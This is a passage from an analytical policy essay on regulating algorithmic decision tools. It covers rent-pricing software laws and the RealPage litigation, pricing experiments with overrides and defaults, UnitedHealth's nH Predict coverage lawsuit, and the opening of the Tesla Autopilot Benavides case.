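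Subsection 3 treats a landlord as entering an unlawful agreement if it "knowingly or with reckless disregard" sets or adjusts rents based on such software's recommendations. The state does not have to prove that landlords agreed with one another, which removes the obstacle that defeated the hub-and-spoke claim in *Gibson*. The subsection applies whether or not the landlord could have refused a recommendation, so it covers a manager who reads a recommended rent and types it in as well as one who leaves auto-accept running. A landlord that buys the software but sets rents without regard to its recommendations does not violate subsection 3.

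Subsection 2 applies to vendors. It forbids anyone to knowingly or recklessly facilitate an agreement between landlords not to compete, including by operating or licensing software that performs a coordinating function. Violations of either subsection can bring civil and criminal penalties under the Donnelly Act, New York's antitrust statute, and injured individuals can sue for triple damages, according to Paul, Weiss' *New York Restricts Use of Algorithms in Setting Residential Rents*.

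The New York law is stricter than the federal judgment on training data. The judgment would let RealPage train models on other landlords' confidential records that are at least a year old. New York's definition of a coordinating function includes historical information and expressly covers training. Software that complied with the judgment could therefore still perform a coordinating function, and a New York landlord that followed its recommendations could break the law.

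The definition also does not mention confidentiality. A vendor that copies asking rents from several landlords' websites arguably collects prices "from" them. If a court agreed, the law would forbid landlords to follow recommendations based entirely on information any prospective tenant could look up.

### RealPage's speech challenge

RealPage sued New York's attorney general, Letitia James, in federal court in Manhattan in late 2025. It asked for a preliminary injunction, which would suspend enforcement of the statute while the case continued, and filed its supporting brief, *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), that December. The company argued that the statute violates the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech by banning advice, according to the case history in Law360's *RealPage, Inc. v. James*.

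James replied that pricing algorithms let landlords charge much more than a competitive market would allow. She also accused RealPage of trying to weaken antitrust enforcement and loosen long-standing limits on commercial speech, according to May (2026) in *RealPage rent-setting ban challenge could erode antitrust laws, New York AG says*. Her concern has some merit, because competitors also use speech to fix prices. If a law could not forbid acting on that speech, much of antitrust law would be in doubt.

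RealPage and New York later disputed the significance of a Supreme Court ruling against Colorado's ban on conversion therapy (Dixon, 2026, *NY, RealPage Spar Over Justices' Conversion Therapy Ruling*). RealPage argued that the ruling, which concerned talk therapy, supported its claim, and New York said the company had mischaracterised the ruling.

On 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni granted the injunction. Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test for Personalized Pricing Laws*, reports that she blocked subsection 3, the provision on landlords. She held that RealPage's recommendations are commercial speech even though software generates them. Commercial speech receives less protection than political speech, and courts judge most limits on it by intermediate scrutiny, which requires a reasonable fit between a law and its goals. She found that RealPage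 was likely to show that the provision fails this test, but called the decision a "close call". She considered the company only "marginally" likely to prevail, as quoted in Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*.

Subsection 3 bars landlords from acting on RealPage's recommendations but leaves RealPage free to make them. The argument for treating it as a limit on speech is that few landlords will pay for advice they are not allowed to follow. Devlin therefore thinks the ruling threatens other laws that restrict pricing recommendations, whether those laws regulate the vendor or the businesses that use the recommendations.

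Subsection 3 does not distinguish advice from automatic price-setting, and neither Devlin nor Law360 reports that the judge did. The distinction could matter a great deal because RealPage's argument is much weaker for auto-accept. When software changes a rent overnight and no one at the landlord has read the new figure, the software is carrying out a pricing decision, which is hard to describe as advice. A narrower statute that banned only automatic acceptance might survive a challenge that subsection 3 does not.

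An earlier case suggests that courts may want to know how the product works. In April 2025 RealPage asked a federal court in California to stop the city of Berkeley from enforcing its own ban on coordinated rent-setting algorithms. The judge declined to block the ordinance immediately and said she needed to know more about the software, according to Bloomberg Law's *RealPage Unlikely to Halt City of Berkeley's AI Rent Pricing Ban* (2025).

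The injunction leaves the provision on vendors in place. That provision is closer to ordinary antitrust law because it concerns helping landlords agree not to compete, whereas subsection 3 treats using the software as itself an agreement. The injunction also stops only the attorney general from enforcing subsection 3, so it does not directly prevent a tenant from suing a landlord for damages, although the landlord could raise the same constitutional objection.

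In October New York asked the court to reconsider and vacate the injunction (Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*). RealPage urged the judge to stand by her ruling (Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*).

### Rules on data as a middle course

A legislature can also ban software from using competitors' confidential data, even if no one coerces a customer. AB 325 originally aimed to do this but was narrowed. Morgan Lewis attributes the change to legislators' worry that an overly broad law could discourage innovation. Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, who wrote the bill, said she had revised it to avoid covering typical business practices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Algorithmic Pricing Restrictions Pass California Legislature* (2025).

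Another California bill that year, SB 52, would have barred the use of competitors' nonpublic data in software that sets or recommends rental terms. It would also have barred vendors from supplying a rental pricing algorithm to two or more customers with the intent that competing landlords use it in the same market. Connecticut has enacted a ban on setting rents with software that uses competitors' nonpublic data.

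Unlike a coercion clause, a data rule of this kind applies to landlords who follow recommendations willingly. It is narrower than New York's ban because landlords can still take advice based on public listings and their own records. In the RealPage case, the limits on data did more to address the alleged harm than the changes to auto-accept did. A vendor could still challenge a data rule on speech grounds, because the rule restricts what information the vendor can base its advice on. But the state could point to a more specific harm, the exchange of confidential information between competitors.

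### Speech and willing customers

A coercion clause should be much easier to defend under the First Amendment than a ban on recommendations. A vendor in California can recommend any price, and its customers can charge it. The law applies when someone attaches a consequence to refusing, and threats and oppressive contract terms are unlikely to be protected as advice. The clause would be harder to defend if courts read "coerces" to include a pricing advisor's persistent persuasion, which is speech.

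The clause's main weakness is that a business that wants higher prices needs no coercion to accept a recommendation to raise them. The Department of Justice alleged that landlords had agreed to use RealPage's software as designed, and many presumably expected to profit from it. The clause matters when a landlord would rather cut its rents to attract its rivals' tenants. Protecting that landlord is worthwhile because one building with lower rents puts pressure on its neighbours. But the clause has no effect in a market where no landlord wants to cut rents.

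California's June draft would also have made a business liable for using a common pricing algorithm if it knew, or should have known, that it was taking part in a scheme to fix prices. Legislators removed that provision. Plaintiffs suing willing participants must now prove an unlawful agreement, though the new pleading rule gives them some help.

New York's ban covers willing participants without that proof, but it also covers landlords who use the software to compete. The business groups that opposed AB 325 argued that retailers use pricing algorithms to offer competitive prices and respond quickly to changes in demand. A landlord might likewise follow a recommendation to cut the rent on a flat that has been empty for a month, which subsection 3 would also forbid. This breadth makes it harder for the state to show a reasonable fit between the ban and the aim of preventing collusion.

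Combining a data rule with a coercion clause looks like the better design. It would stop vendors from pooling confidential records and penalising refusals, while leaving landlords free to take advice based on other information. It would not cover landlords who leave auto-accept on because nobody thought to change it. How much that matters depends on how often people keep a default they would not have chosen.

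## Whether defaults and overrides change behaviour: the experiments

Many people keep a default they would not have chosen, but careful reviews find smaller effects than the best-known studies do. Firms can also undo a default when they profit from doing so. The effects of overrides are harder to predict. In one pricing experiment, participants who could override an algorithm's recommendations ended up with lower prices than those who had no algorithm. In another, participants who kept full control of their pricing rules still followed the software's prompts towards higher prices.

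### A pricing game with an optional algorithm

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) reports the first experiment, which had 300 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam. Each participant ran a firm with one rival. Both firms sold the same product, which cost nothing to make, to 60 simulated customers. All 60 bought from the cheaper firm if it charged no more than 4 talers, the experiment's currency, and they split evenly if the prices were equal. After each round there was a 95 per cent chance of another, so nobody knew when a game would end. Everyone played five games and changed rivals between games.

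A hundred participants set every price themselves. Another hundred could ask for an algorithm's recommendations at the start of each game. If they did, the recommended price appeared in the price field each round, and they could accept it or type over it, as in the pre-filled version of the self-storage software. The last hundred could let the same algorithm set their prices for a whole game, which amounts to an autopilot mode without an override.

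The algorithm had learned its strategy by trial and error in simulated markets. It starts by charging 4, the most that customers will pay, and continues as long as both firms charged 4 in the previous round. If either firm charges a different price, the algorithm charges 1 until both firms have charged 1 in the same round, then returns to 4. Two copies playing each other therefore charge 4 in every round.

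Undercutting the algorithm does not pay. When both firms charge 4, each sells to 30 customers and earns 120. A firm that drops to 3 sells to all 60 and earns 180, while its rival earns nothing. In the next round the algorithm charges 1, and the undercutter can match it, earn 30 and bring the price back to 4. The second round has a 95 per cent chance of happening, so the undercutter's expected earnings over the two rounds are 208.5, compared with 234 if it had kept its price at 4. Undercutting would pay only if the chance of another round were below two-thirds.

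An undercutter who repeats this cycle averages 105 a round and leaves the algorithm's user with 15. The cycle reduces the undercutter's average by 15 a round and the user's by 105.

### Why prices fell

The participants knew that the algorithm could raise their profits. They had practised against it and had seen what earlier players earned with and without it. The table shows how many used it and the average market price. The market price is the lower of the two firms' prices.

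| Group | Used the algorithm, first game | Used the algorithm, last game | Price, first game | Price, last game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | – | – | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Recommendation with override | 86% | 77% | 2.09 | 2.22 |
| Full delegation | 70% | 47% | 3.16 | 2.72 |

Across all five games, adoption ranged from 45 to 86 per cent. The option to override made people more willing to use the algorithm, as Normann and colleagues had predicted. By the last game, both algorithm groups charged less than the group without an algorithm, although the researchers had expected them to charge more.

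Delegation raised prices in the first game because so many participants chose it, and any two firms that both delegated charged 4 throughout. But in about half the pairs over the five games, only one firm delegated. In 44 of 127 such markets, the other participant used the undercutting cycle. Algorithm users who faced this cycle earned an average of 21.1 a round, compared with 90.4 for algorithm users who did not face it. Many participants then stopped delegating. Normann and colleagues think the undercutters cared more about beating their rivals than about earning the most, since they were giving up money and had good reason to know it.

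Participants without an algorithm moved in the opposite direction. They gradually learned to keep prices high, and by the last game they averaged 3.12.

In the recommendation group, overrides kept prices low from the start. When the algorithm recommended 4, participants followed it between 50 and 79 per cent of the time, depending on the game. When it recommended 1, between 32 and 43 per cent charged more. These attempts to raise the price backfired, because the algorithm kept recommending 1 until both firms charged 1 at the same time. Even when both firms had asked for recommendations, the market price averaged only about 2.5.

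The result for recommendations is stronger than the one for full delegation. In the last game, the gap between the group with recommendations and the group without an algorithm was significant on both tests Normann and colleagues used. The smaller gap for full delegation was significant in a regression but not in a simpler comparison of group averages.

### What a vendor could change

Nobody in the laboratory pressed participants to use the algorithm. They could drop it before each new game, and they could override a recommendation with a few keystrokes, without giving a reason or calling a superior. RealPage's alleged methods were designed to remove this freedom.

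The results suggest what a vendor could gain by removing the override. The same algorithm produced a price of 4 when both firms had handed over control and about 2.5 when both could override it. Requiring customers to follow the algorithm would push them towards the higher price. The experiment is therefore good evidence for protecting overrides, but it gives little reason to think pricing software is harmless when a vendor enforces compliance.

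The market was also much simpler than a rental market. A firm that undercut its only rival won every customer, whereas a landlord who cuts the rent fills a few empty apartments. Undercutting broke up high prices in the laboratory, but landlords may do it less often because they have less to gain.

### Choosing a rule once

In the second experiment, reported in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) asked 966 people online to build a pricing rule on a dashboard modelled on those that software companies offer to online sellers. A rule might match the rival's price after losing a sale and keep the current price after winning one. Each rule then set prices between 2 and 10 for 50 periods. Each pair of participants played five games and could revise their rules only between games.

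Every participant could build any rule, but the dashboards differed. With a plain dashboard, the average market price was 3.43. A warning about "price wars" raised it to about 4.13. Another version also had a button that filled in a tit-for-tat rule, which copies the rival's last price, and a message that both sellers would earn more if they used the rule and started at 10. That raised the average to about 5.28. Tit-for-tat made up 40 per cent of the rules in this group, compared with 8 per cent with the plain dashboard. A chatbot that gave neutral advice made no significant difference.

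Participants who ignored the button still had to build a rule, so it was not a default setting. A true default might have had a larger effect. The effect also did not depend entirely on both sellers seeing the same message. When Hillenbrand and colleagues matched rules from the button group against rules from the plain dashboard, prices were still 0.63 higher than when they matched two plain-dashboard rules.

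They conclude that human control does not protect against a vendor's influence, since that influence works through the people in control. This seems right for decisions that people make once and then leave to software, such as a landlord's choice of auto-accept limits. The proposed RealPage judgment still lets the company's advisors discuss those settings with clients. Chen (2026) likewise argues in *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox* that regulators should look at structural features, such as long-term commitment to a pricing strategy, instead of searching for humanlike collusion.

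Removing people entirely could raise prices further. Hillenbrand and colleagues also had language models build the rules, and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, produced the highest prices in the study when its reasoning mode was on.

### What a vendor would build into its algorithm

Neither experiment includes a vendor that designs its software for profit. *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington and Ortner, 2025) models such a vendor mathematically. The vendor can see how strong demand is in each part of a market, which its customers cannot, and charges a fee for recommended prices. Each firm decides independently whether to buy the software and whether to follow its recommendations.

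In the model, the vendor does best by keeping the average price where it would be if each firm had the same information about demand and designed its own algorithm. Recommending inflated prices could raise its customers' profits, but a firm without the software could undercut those prices and would gain more from them than the customers would. Firms would then pay less for the software.

But the vendor makes prices more sensitive to demand. Suppose every storage company in a region uses the software, storage costs nothing to provide, and a company's sales respond twice as strongly to its own price as to its rivals' average price. Demand is strong in half the districts and weak in the other half. If companies designing their own algorithms would charge $150 in the strong districts and $90 in the weak ones, then in the model the vendor would recommend up to $165 in the strong districts and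 as little as $75 in the weak ones. The average price is $120 with or without the vendor.

No single company wants to follow those recommendations, because if its rivals charged the recommended $165 and $75, it would earn the most by charging about $154 and $86. The vendor enforces the recommendations with an adherence requirement, threatening to cut off any customer that departs from them. The more customers value future access, the further apart the vendor can set the two prices. Without the threat, the vendor could get companies to follow only the $150 and $90 they would have chosen anyway.

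A ban on adherence requirements, such as California's coercion clause, would therefore lower prices in strong markets and raise them in weak ones, without changing the average. This benefit is much smaller than the laboratory results suggest, and it depends on the assumption that firms have no agreement with one another or with the vendor.

The model also fits RealPage imperfectly. It predicts that customers follow every recommendation, but Harrington and Ortner acknowledge that landlords using RealPage accepted fewer than half. The Department of Justice alleged that RealPage's software held back rent cuts, whereas the vendor in the model cuts prices sharply when demand is weak. Harrington has worked for a defendant in private litigation over this kind of software, although the paper states that no party to the case funded or reviewed it.

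Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement to Adopt a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, shows that when firms coordinate their decisions to adopt pricing software, its users' average price rises with the share of firms using it, whereas the average does not change when firms adopt it independently. Economists can look for this pattern in rents.

### Evidence from apartment rents

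In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2026), Calder-Wang and Kim combined data on rents and occupancy in 50 American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019 with records of which management companies used pricing software. During the 2008–2010 recession, buildings with the software had lower rents and fewer empty apartments than comparable buildings without it. During the 2014–2016 recovery, they had higher rents and more empty apartments. This fits a model in which the software makes prices more sensitive to demand, though it may simply have helped managers react faster.

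Other results point towards coordination. Where more buildings in a neighbourhood used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. If the software only helped landlords react faster, rents and occupancy would move in the same direction. Higher costs in those neighbourhoods could also explain the pattern, so Calder-Wang and Kim estimated tenants' demand in ten cities and tested whether landlords using the same software set rents to maximise their joint profit or each maximised its own. Joint profit maximisation fitted the data better for the period before RealPage bought its main rival in 2017. The researchers found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different software. Their test cannot show whether landlords agreed to anything.

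Estimates of the cost to renters vary widely:

- The paper, dated 18 February 2026, puts the extra charge at $25 a month for each of 4.2 million apartments. It gives an annual total of about $1.5 billion, although those figures multiply to $1.26 billion.
- Slides that Calder-Wang and Kim presented at the FTC six days later give $53 a month. The average rent in their ten-city sample was $1,431, so the two estimates are just under 2 and 4 per cent of rent.
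- The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also tried to isolate the effect of coordination. Its estimate was $70 a month, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to a summary by a housing advocacy group, NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs of Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*.

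An analysis published by PYMNTS gives a reason to expect a small effect. Most apartment buildings are nearly full, so a landlord has little room for tenants who leave a rival because of higher rent. Competition between the two is therefore already weak, and coordination adds little to their profits. Whether the increase reflects collusion at all is still in dispute. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, try to separate collusion from the effect of landlords having better information.

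The rent data show which buildings' managers used the software but not which settings they used, which is the main gap for a rule on deployment conditions. Without the settings, the data cannot show whether rents rose more where auto-accept was on or where managers rarely overrode the software.

### How strong defaults are in general

The classic evidence on defaults comes from pensions. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan unless they declined. Participation reached 86 per cent, nearly 50 percentage points higher than among earlier recruits, who had to sign up. The default also kept many new participants at a low contribution rate, 3 per cent of pay, and in the preset investment fund, a combination that hardly anyone had chosen before.

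*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. At that size, about three-quarters of people given a default would be closer to the preset option than the average person without one. Results varied widely between studies. Defaults worked better when people took them as a recommendation or as the status quo.

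Published averages like this are probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish striking results. *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed a different and broader collection of studies covering many kinds of nudge. Correcting for publication bias cut the average effect from 0.43 to 0.04, and the evidence for the category that includes defaults was inconclusive. The pension result, which was large and came from a real workplace, still stands, but a legislature should not assume an effect of 0.68 for an untested setting in a software product.

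Willis (2013), in *When Nudges Fail: Slippery Defaults*, studied a default that went against the interests of the firms applying it. From 2010, American banks could not charge overdraft fees on cash withdrawals or one-off debit card purchases unless the customer had opted in. Banks earned a lot from these fees and campaigned for customers to opt in. The people who overdrew most often, and so had the most to lose, were especially likely to opt in.

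Willis concludes that customers will not keep a default set by law when firms have a motive to oppose it and access to those customers, and when the customers find the choice confusing and have no settled preference. The employer in the pension study had no comparable reason to talk its staff out of saving.

### When a rule on defaults should work

A required default is most likely to work when the vendor earns little from the alternative. RealPage, like the banks, stood to gain from the alternative, and it allegedly trained its advisors to persuade hesitant landlords to use auto-accept. If a law had only required auto-accept to be off at the start, the advisors would have needed one more conversation with each client to get it turned on. Such a law would also have to stop the vendor from rewarding its staff or customers for changing the setting.

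A default's effect depends just as much on the customer's own interests. People mainly stick with defaults when they are inattentive or unsure, so a default is unlikely to stop a landlord who expects auto-accept to raise profits. When the person choosing the setting gains from it and someone else pays, as tenants do, the law has to restrict the feature itself.

Requiring a person to approve each output works only if that person has a reason to check it. Participants in the Düsseldorf and Potsdam experiment had their own money at stake and saw the result of every price immediately. A property manager reviewing dozens of floor plans before 9:30 has less time and less to gain, and users of AI coding agents approve most of the requests they see. People are more likely to review outputs carefully if a rule requires approval only for a few consequential decisions than if it requires approval for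 everything.

A rule about defaults also does not cover the influence vendors have while customers set up the software. The tit-for-tat button raised prices even though it was optional. A legislature could forbid vendors from recommending the same preset to competing sellers, but that would restrict advice and face the same First Amendment objection that led a judge to block part of New York's law.

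## Health insurance: staff told to follow an algorithm's prediction

A person who must approve an algorithm's output has little reason to reject it if a manager penalises disagreement. A lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth Group raises this problem, which the proposed RealPage judgment does not address. Patients and the estates of patients allege that the company cut care short by relying on nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. According to news reports, managers also set targets for staff to stay close to its forecasts.

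### How a forecast becomes a review date

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages the care of patients who move from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. naviHealth developed nH Predict and employs the staff who use it, so it is both vendor and deployer. UnitedHealth renamed naviHealth Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, but the court papers still use the old name.

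The tool compares a patient with about six million earlier ones, using facts such as her diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. Its report estimates her length of stay, the therapy she will need, the function she is likely to regain, her risk of returning to hospital and the help she will need afterwards. It also shows where similar patients went next.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed with sworn statements from naviHealth managers, describes how care coordinators, usually nurses or therapists, use the report to plan a patient's discharge and to help choose the date of the next coverage review. At the review, the coordinator, who may not deny care, collects the facility's records and either approves a longer stay or refers the case to a medical director, who is a physician.

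Medicare pays for a skilled nursing facility if the patient needs skilled care every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only there. This test concerns the patient's current condition, whereas nH Predict estimates how long similar people stayed. If five patients with the same profile need 11, 13, 15, 20 and 26 days, a forecast of 17 days matches their average, but three of them need less time and two need more.

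### A target of one per cent

The health news site STAT reported from internal documents that in 2023 naviHealth aimed to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days forecast by the algorithm nH Predict, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. Potter, who recounts the report in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026), is a former insurance executive and a prominent critic of the industry. If the report is accurate, naviHealth imposed an adherence requirement on its own employees. RealPage used the same 1 per cent margin to count a recommendation as accepted.

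One per cent of 17 days is about four hours. If managers applied the target to each patient, a coordinator could meet it only by ending every stay on the forecast day. The patients who needed 20 and 26 days would together lose 12 days of care. If managers applied it to a coordinator's average, she could meet it with the same five patients without cutting any stays, but she would still have to shorten stays whenever sicker patients pushed her average above the forecast.

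An insurer has legitimate reasons to track the gap between forecast and actual stays. UnitedHealth points out that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs, and a coordinator whose patients always stay too long may be slow to arrange help at home. But a 1 per cent margin leaves almost no room for delays caused by illness rather than poor planning.

### What the reversal rate can prove

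The first named plaintiff in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that it did not cover his care after the denial but disputes the plaintiffs' account of how it made such decisions.

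The lawsuit is best known for the claim that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate, a figure that comes from appeals. *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) separates two allegations: that patients won more than 90 per cent of appeals against claim denials, and more than 80 per cent of appeals against refusals to authorise care in advance. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed.

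At those rates, 20 of every 10,000 patients who received a denial would appeal, and 18 would win. Nobody would have re-examined the other 9,980 cases, so the share of wrongful denials could be anywhere from 0.2 per cent to almost 100 per cent. It is probably below 90 per cent, because patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal. A denial may also be reversed even if the forecast was right, because the patient supplied new records or the reviewer misapplied Medicare's test.

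High reversal rates are also common across the industry. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance authorisation in 2023. Patients appealed about 12 per cent of those denials and won more than 80 per cent of the appeals. An 80 per cent reversal rate is therefore weak evidence about nH Predict in particular, and UnitedHealth objects that the complaint's allegation about denials appears to rest on market-wide data. The figures do support the narrower point that an insurer rarely has to pay for care it wrongly denied when few patients appeal.

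A Senate investigation offers better evidence: according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), it found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase alone cannot show how much nH Predict contributed, because naviHealth also brought new staff and procedures, and the investigators examined other software too, including a model for automatic authorisations.

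### A promise that physicians would decide

UnitedHealth dismissed the case as "unfounded allegations" in a statement to The Minnesota Star Tribune (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025). The company says nH Predict helps staff plan care. It says only medical directors deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool.

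One of UnitedHealth's sworn statements complicates that account. From 2019 until May 2023, staff who reviewed requests for admission to a nursing facility ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a case to a medical director. The company says the directors never relied on the reports to deny admission. The timing may help it against one plaintiff, the estate of William Hull, because UnitedHealth refused to authorise his nursing care in July 2023, two months after it says the practice ended.

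Judge John Tunheim has not ruled on whether the tool decided anyone's coverage. In the court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), he excused the plaintiffs from completing Medicare's appeals process because he considered it futile for them, but found that the Medicare Act overrides most of their state-law claims. The claims he dismissed included unfair insurance practices and unfair competition, according to the law firm AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*.

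Two of the seven claims survived, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the implied duty to carry out a contract in good faith. Both rest on the "evidence of coverage", the document that sets out a plan's terms, which stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The judge wrote that the court only had to decide whether the insurer "complied with its own written documents" (quoted in Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025). The court is thus enforcing a condition that UnitedHealth wrote. Unlike RealPage's tenants, the patients are parties to the contract, so they can sue for breach. But the insurer could drop the promise from a later year's document, and patients who enrolled under the new terms would not have this claim.

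The case is far from trial, and the court has not yet decided whether the plaintiffs may represent other patients as a class. They want compensation for premiums that they say paid for a claims review they never received (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that it had raised this too late, but Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins allowed the amendment on 1 September (*Minute Entry*, 2026).

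In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for the plaintiffs' class motion and December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial. She has since postponed an earlier deadline for expert evidence and asked both sides to propose new dates for the rest. Georgetown Law's list of filings includes another scheduling order from 18 September, so the later dates may have changed too.

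### Rules about the decision

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) issued a rule in April 2023 that applies to Medicare Advantage coverage from January 2024. Insurers must base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's own medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. Before an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other health professional with relevant expertise must review the case. Under CMS guidance from February 2024, an insurer may use an algorithm like nH Predict to predict a patient's length of stay but may not end care on the prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient and find that she no longer qualifies.

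California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, to deny care as medically unnecessary. Insurers may use AI in the review, but the software may not deny, delay or change care on that ground. The software must consider the patient's own history and circumstances instead of relying solely on group data, and regulators may inspect it. SB 1120 probably would not help patients like the *Lokken* plaintiffs, because the Medicare Act generally overrides state rules for Medicare Advantage plans.

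Both rules require an individual decision, so they would apply equally to an insurer that used a very simple model or the most advanced one available. They do not set a standard of accuracy for forecasts or limit how capable the model may be. They also do not expressly forbid an employer to judge its staff by how closely patients' stays match the forecast.

### What a physician's signature leaves untouched

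A coordinator with a 1 per cent target might have a patient whose forecast is 17 days and who is still weak on day 16. She could approve another week herself, but the extra days would count against her. If she refers the case to a medical director, a denial would keep her on target. Even if the director reads every referred file carefully and signs only justified denials, the target has still influenced which patients are reviewed and when. Coordinators also plan discharges with families and facilities. If a family accepts the forecast date, there may be no disputed denial for a physician to review.

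A careful physician limits the harm, because a patient who still meets Medicare's test on day 17 should get more days, but only if she has enough time and no target of her own. naviHealth has about 122 medical directors and roughly 1,960 staff who can refer cases to them, or about 16 for each director. If each of them referred one case a day, a director working eight hours would have 30 minutes per case, or ten minutes if they each referred three.

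A doctor's signature on a denial can also involve very little review. In a separate lawsuit, plaintiffs allege that a system called PxDx let doctors at the insurer Cigna deny claims in batches, at about one a second. UnitedHealth has agreed to produce documents showing that its medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they denied. Those documents would be good evidence of the directors' independence, but they would not address the targets for coordinators.

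A signature rule can therefore stop software from denying care by itself, but it does little to protect the staff who prepare the cases from being required to follow the software's forecasts. A more direct rule would forbid insurers to evaluate, pay or discipline staff according to how closely patients' stays match a forecast. California's ban on coercing another business to accept a recommended price is only a partial model for this, because it probably does not protect a company's own staff. An insurer could try to avoid the direct rule by setting a target for average length of stay that is calculated from the forecasts without mentioning them. A regulator would therefore have to examine patients' actual stays as well as the written targets.

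### The evidence a regulator would need

UnitedHealth argued that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant to the lawsuit because coordinators cannot deny care. Elkins disagreed, and in March 2026 she ordered the company to hand over evaluation, pay and discipline records for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay. The records must go back to November 2017, before naviHealth began working for UnitedHealth, so the plaintiffs can check whether incentives changed when the tool came into use.

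She did not require the company to produce nH Predict's source code, data or rules. A regulator looking for an adherence requirement could also start without them, since the same code can run with or without a staff target. A UnitedHealth personnel director stated under oath that personnel files generally leave out managers' notes and informal reprimands, so a clean file would not prove that a coordinator was free to disagree. Emails, training materials and interviews with former staff might supply the missing evidence.

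A regulator could use data on patients' stays to test whether the pressure worked. A close match between forecasts and stays would not prove that it did, because an accurate tool would produce one even if coordinators ignored it. The regulator could check whether the match became closer after managers tightened the target without changing the model. It could also have the insurer hide the forecast from coordinators for a random group of patients. If stays clustered around the forecast only when coordinators could see it, the forecast must have influenced the stays. To separate the target's effect from ordinary trust in the tool, the regulator would also need a group of coordinators who saw the forecasts but had no target.

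The medical directors' records would show how often they approved the cases that coordinators referred and how long they spent on each. Independent physicians could re-examine a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed. That would give a direct estimate of how often the insurer wrongly denied care, which the plaintiffs' 90 per cent figure cannot.

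## Tesla Autopilot: liability for where and how a system can be switched on

naviHealth's coordinators reportedly risked discipline for departing from a forecast. Drivers using Tesla Autopilot, software that steers a car within its lane and adjusts its speed, can take over at any moment without penalty. The danger is that they stop watching the road and don't notice when they need to. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Miami jury found in August 2025 that Tesla shared the blame for a fatal crash, after hearing that the company let drivers switch the software on where it was not designed to work.

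### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S about 100 miles home from Boca Raton to Key Largo, Florida. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's pretrial *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), he had switched on Autopilot on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road that meets another road at a T-junction with a stop sign.

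Tesla Autopilot had two main parts. Autosteer kept the car in its lane, and Traffic-Aware Cruise Control managed its speed. The cruise control would not go above 45 miles per hour on this kind of road. McGee overrode it by pressing the accelerator and took the car to 62, while leaving Autosteer to steer. Just over a minute before the crash, the dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake.

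McGee was trying to book a flight by phone when he dropped the phone and bent down to find it, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but sounded no alarm and did not apply its emergency brakes. Tesla Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the collision, when the car was about 150 feet away.

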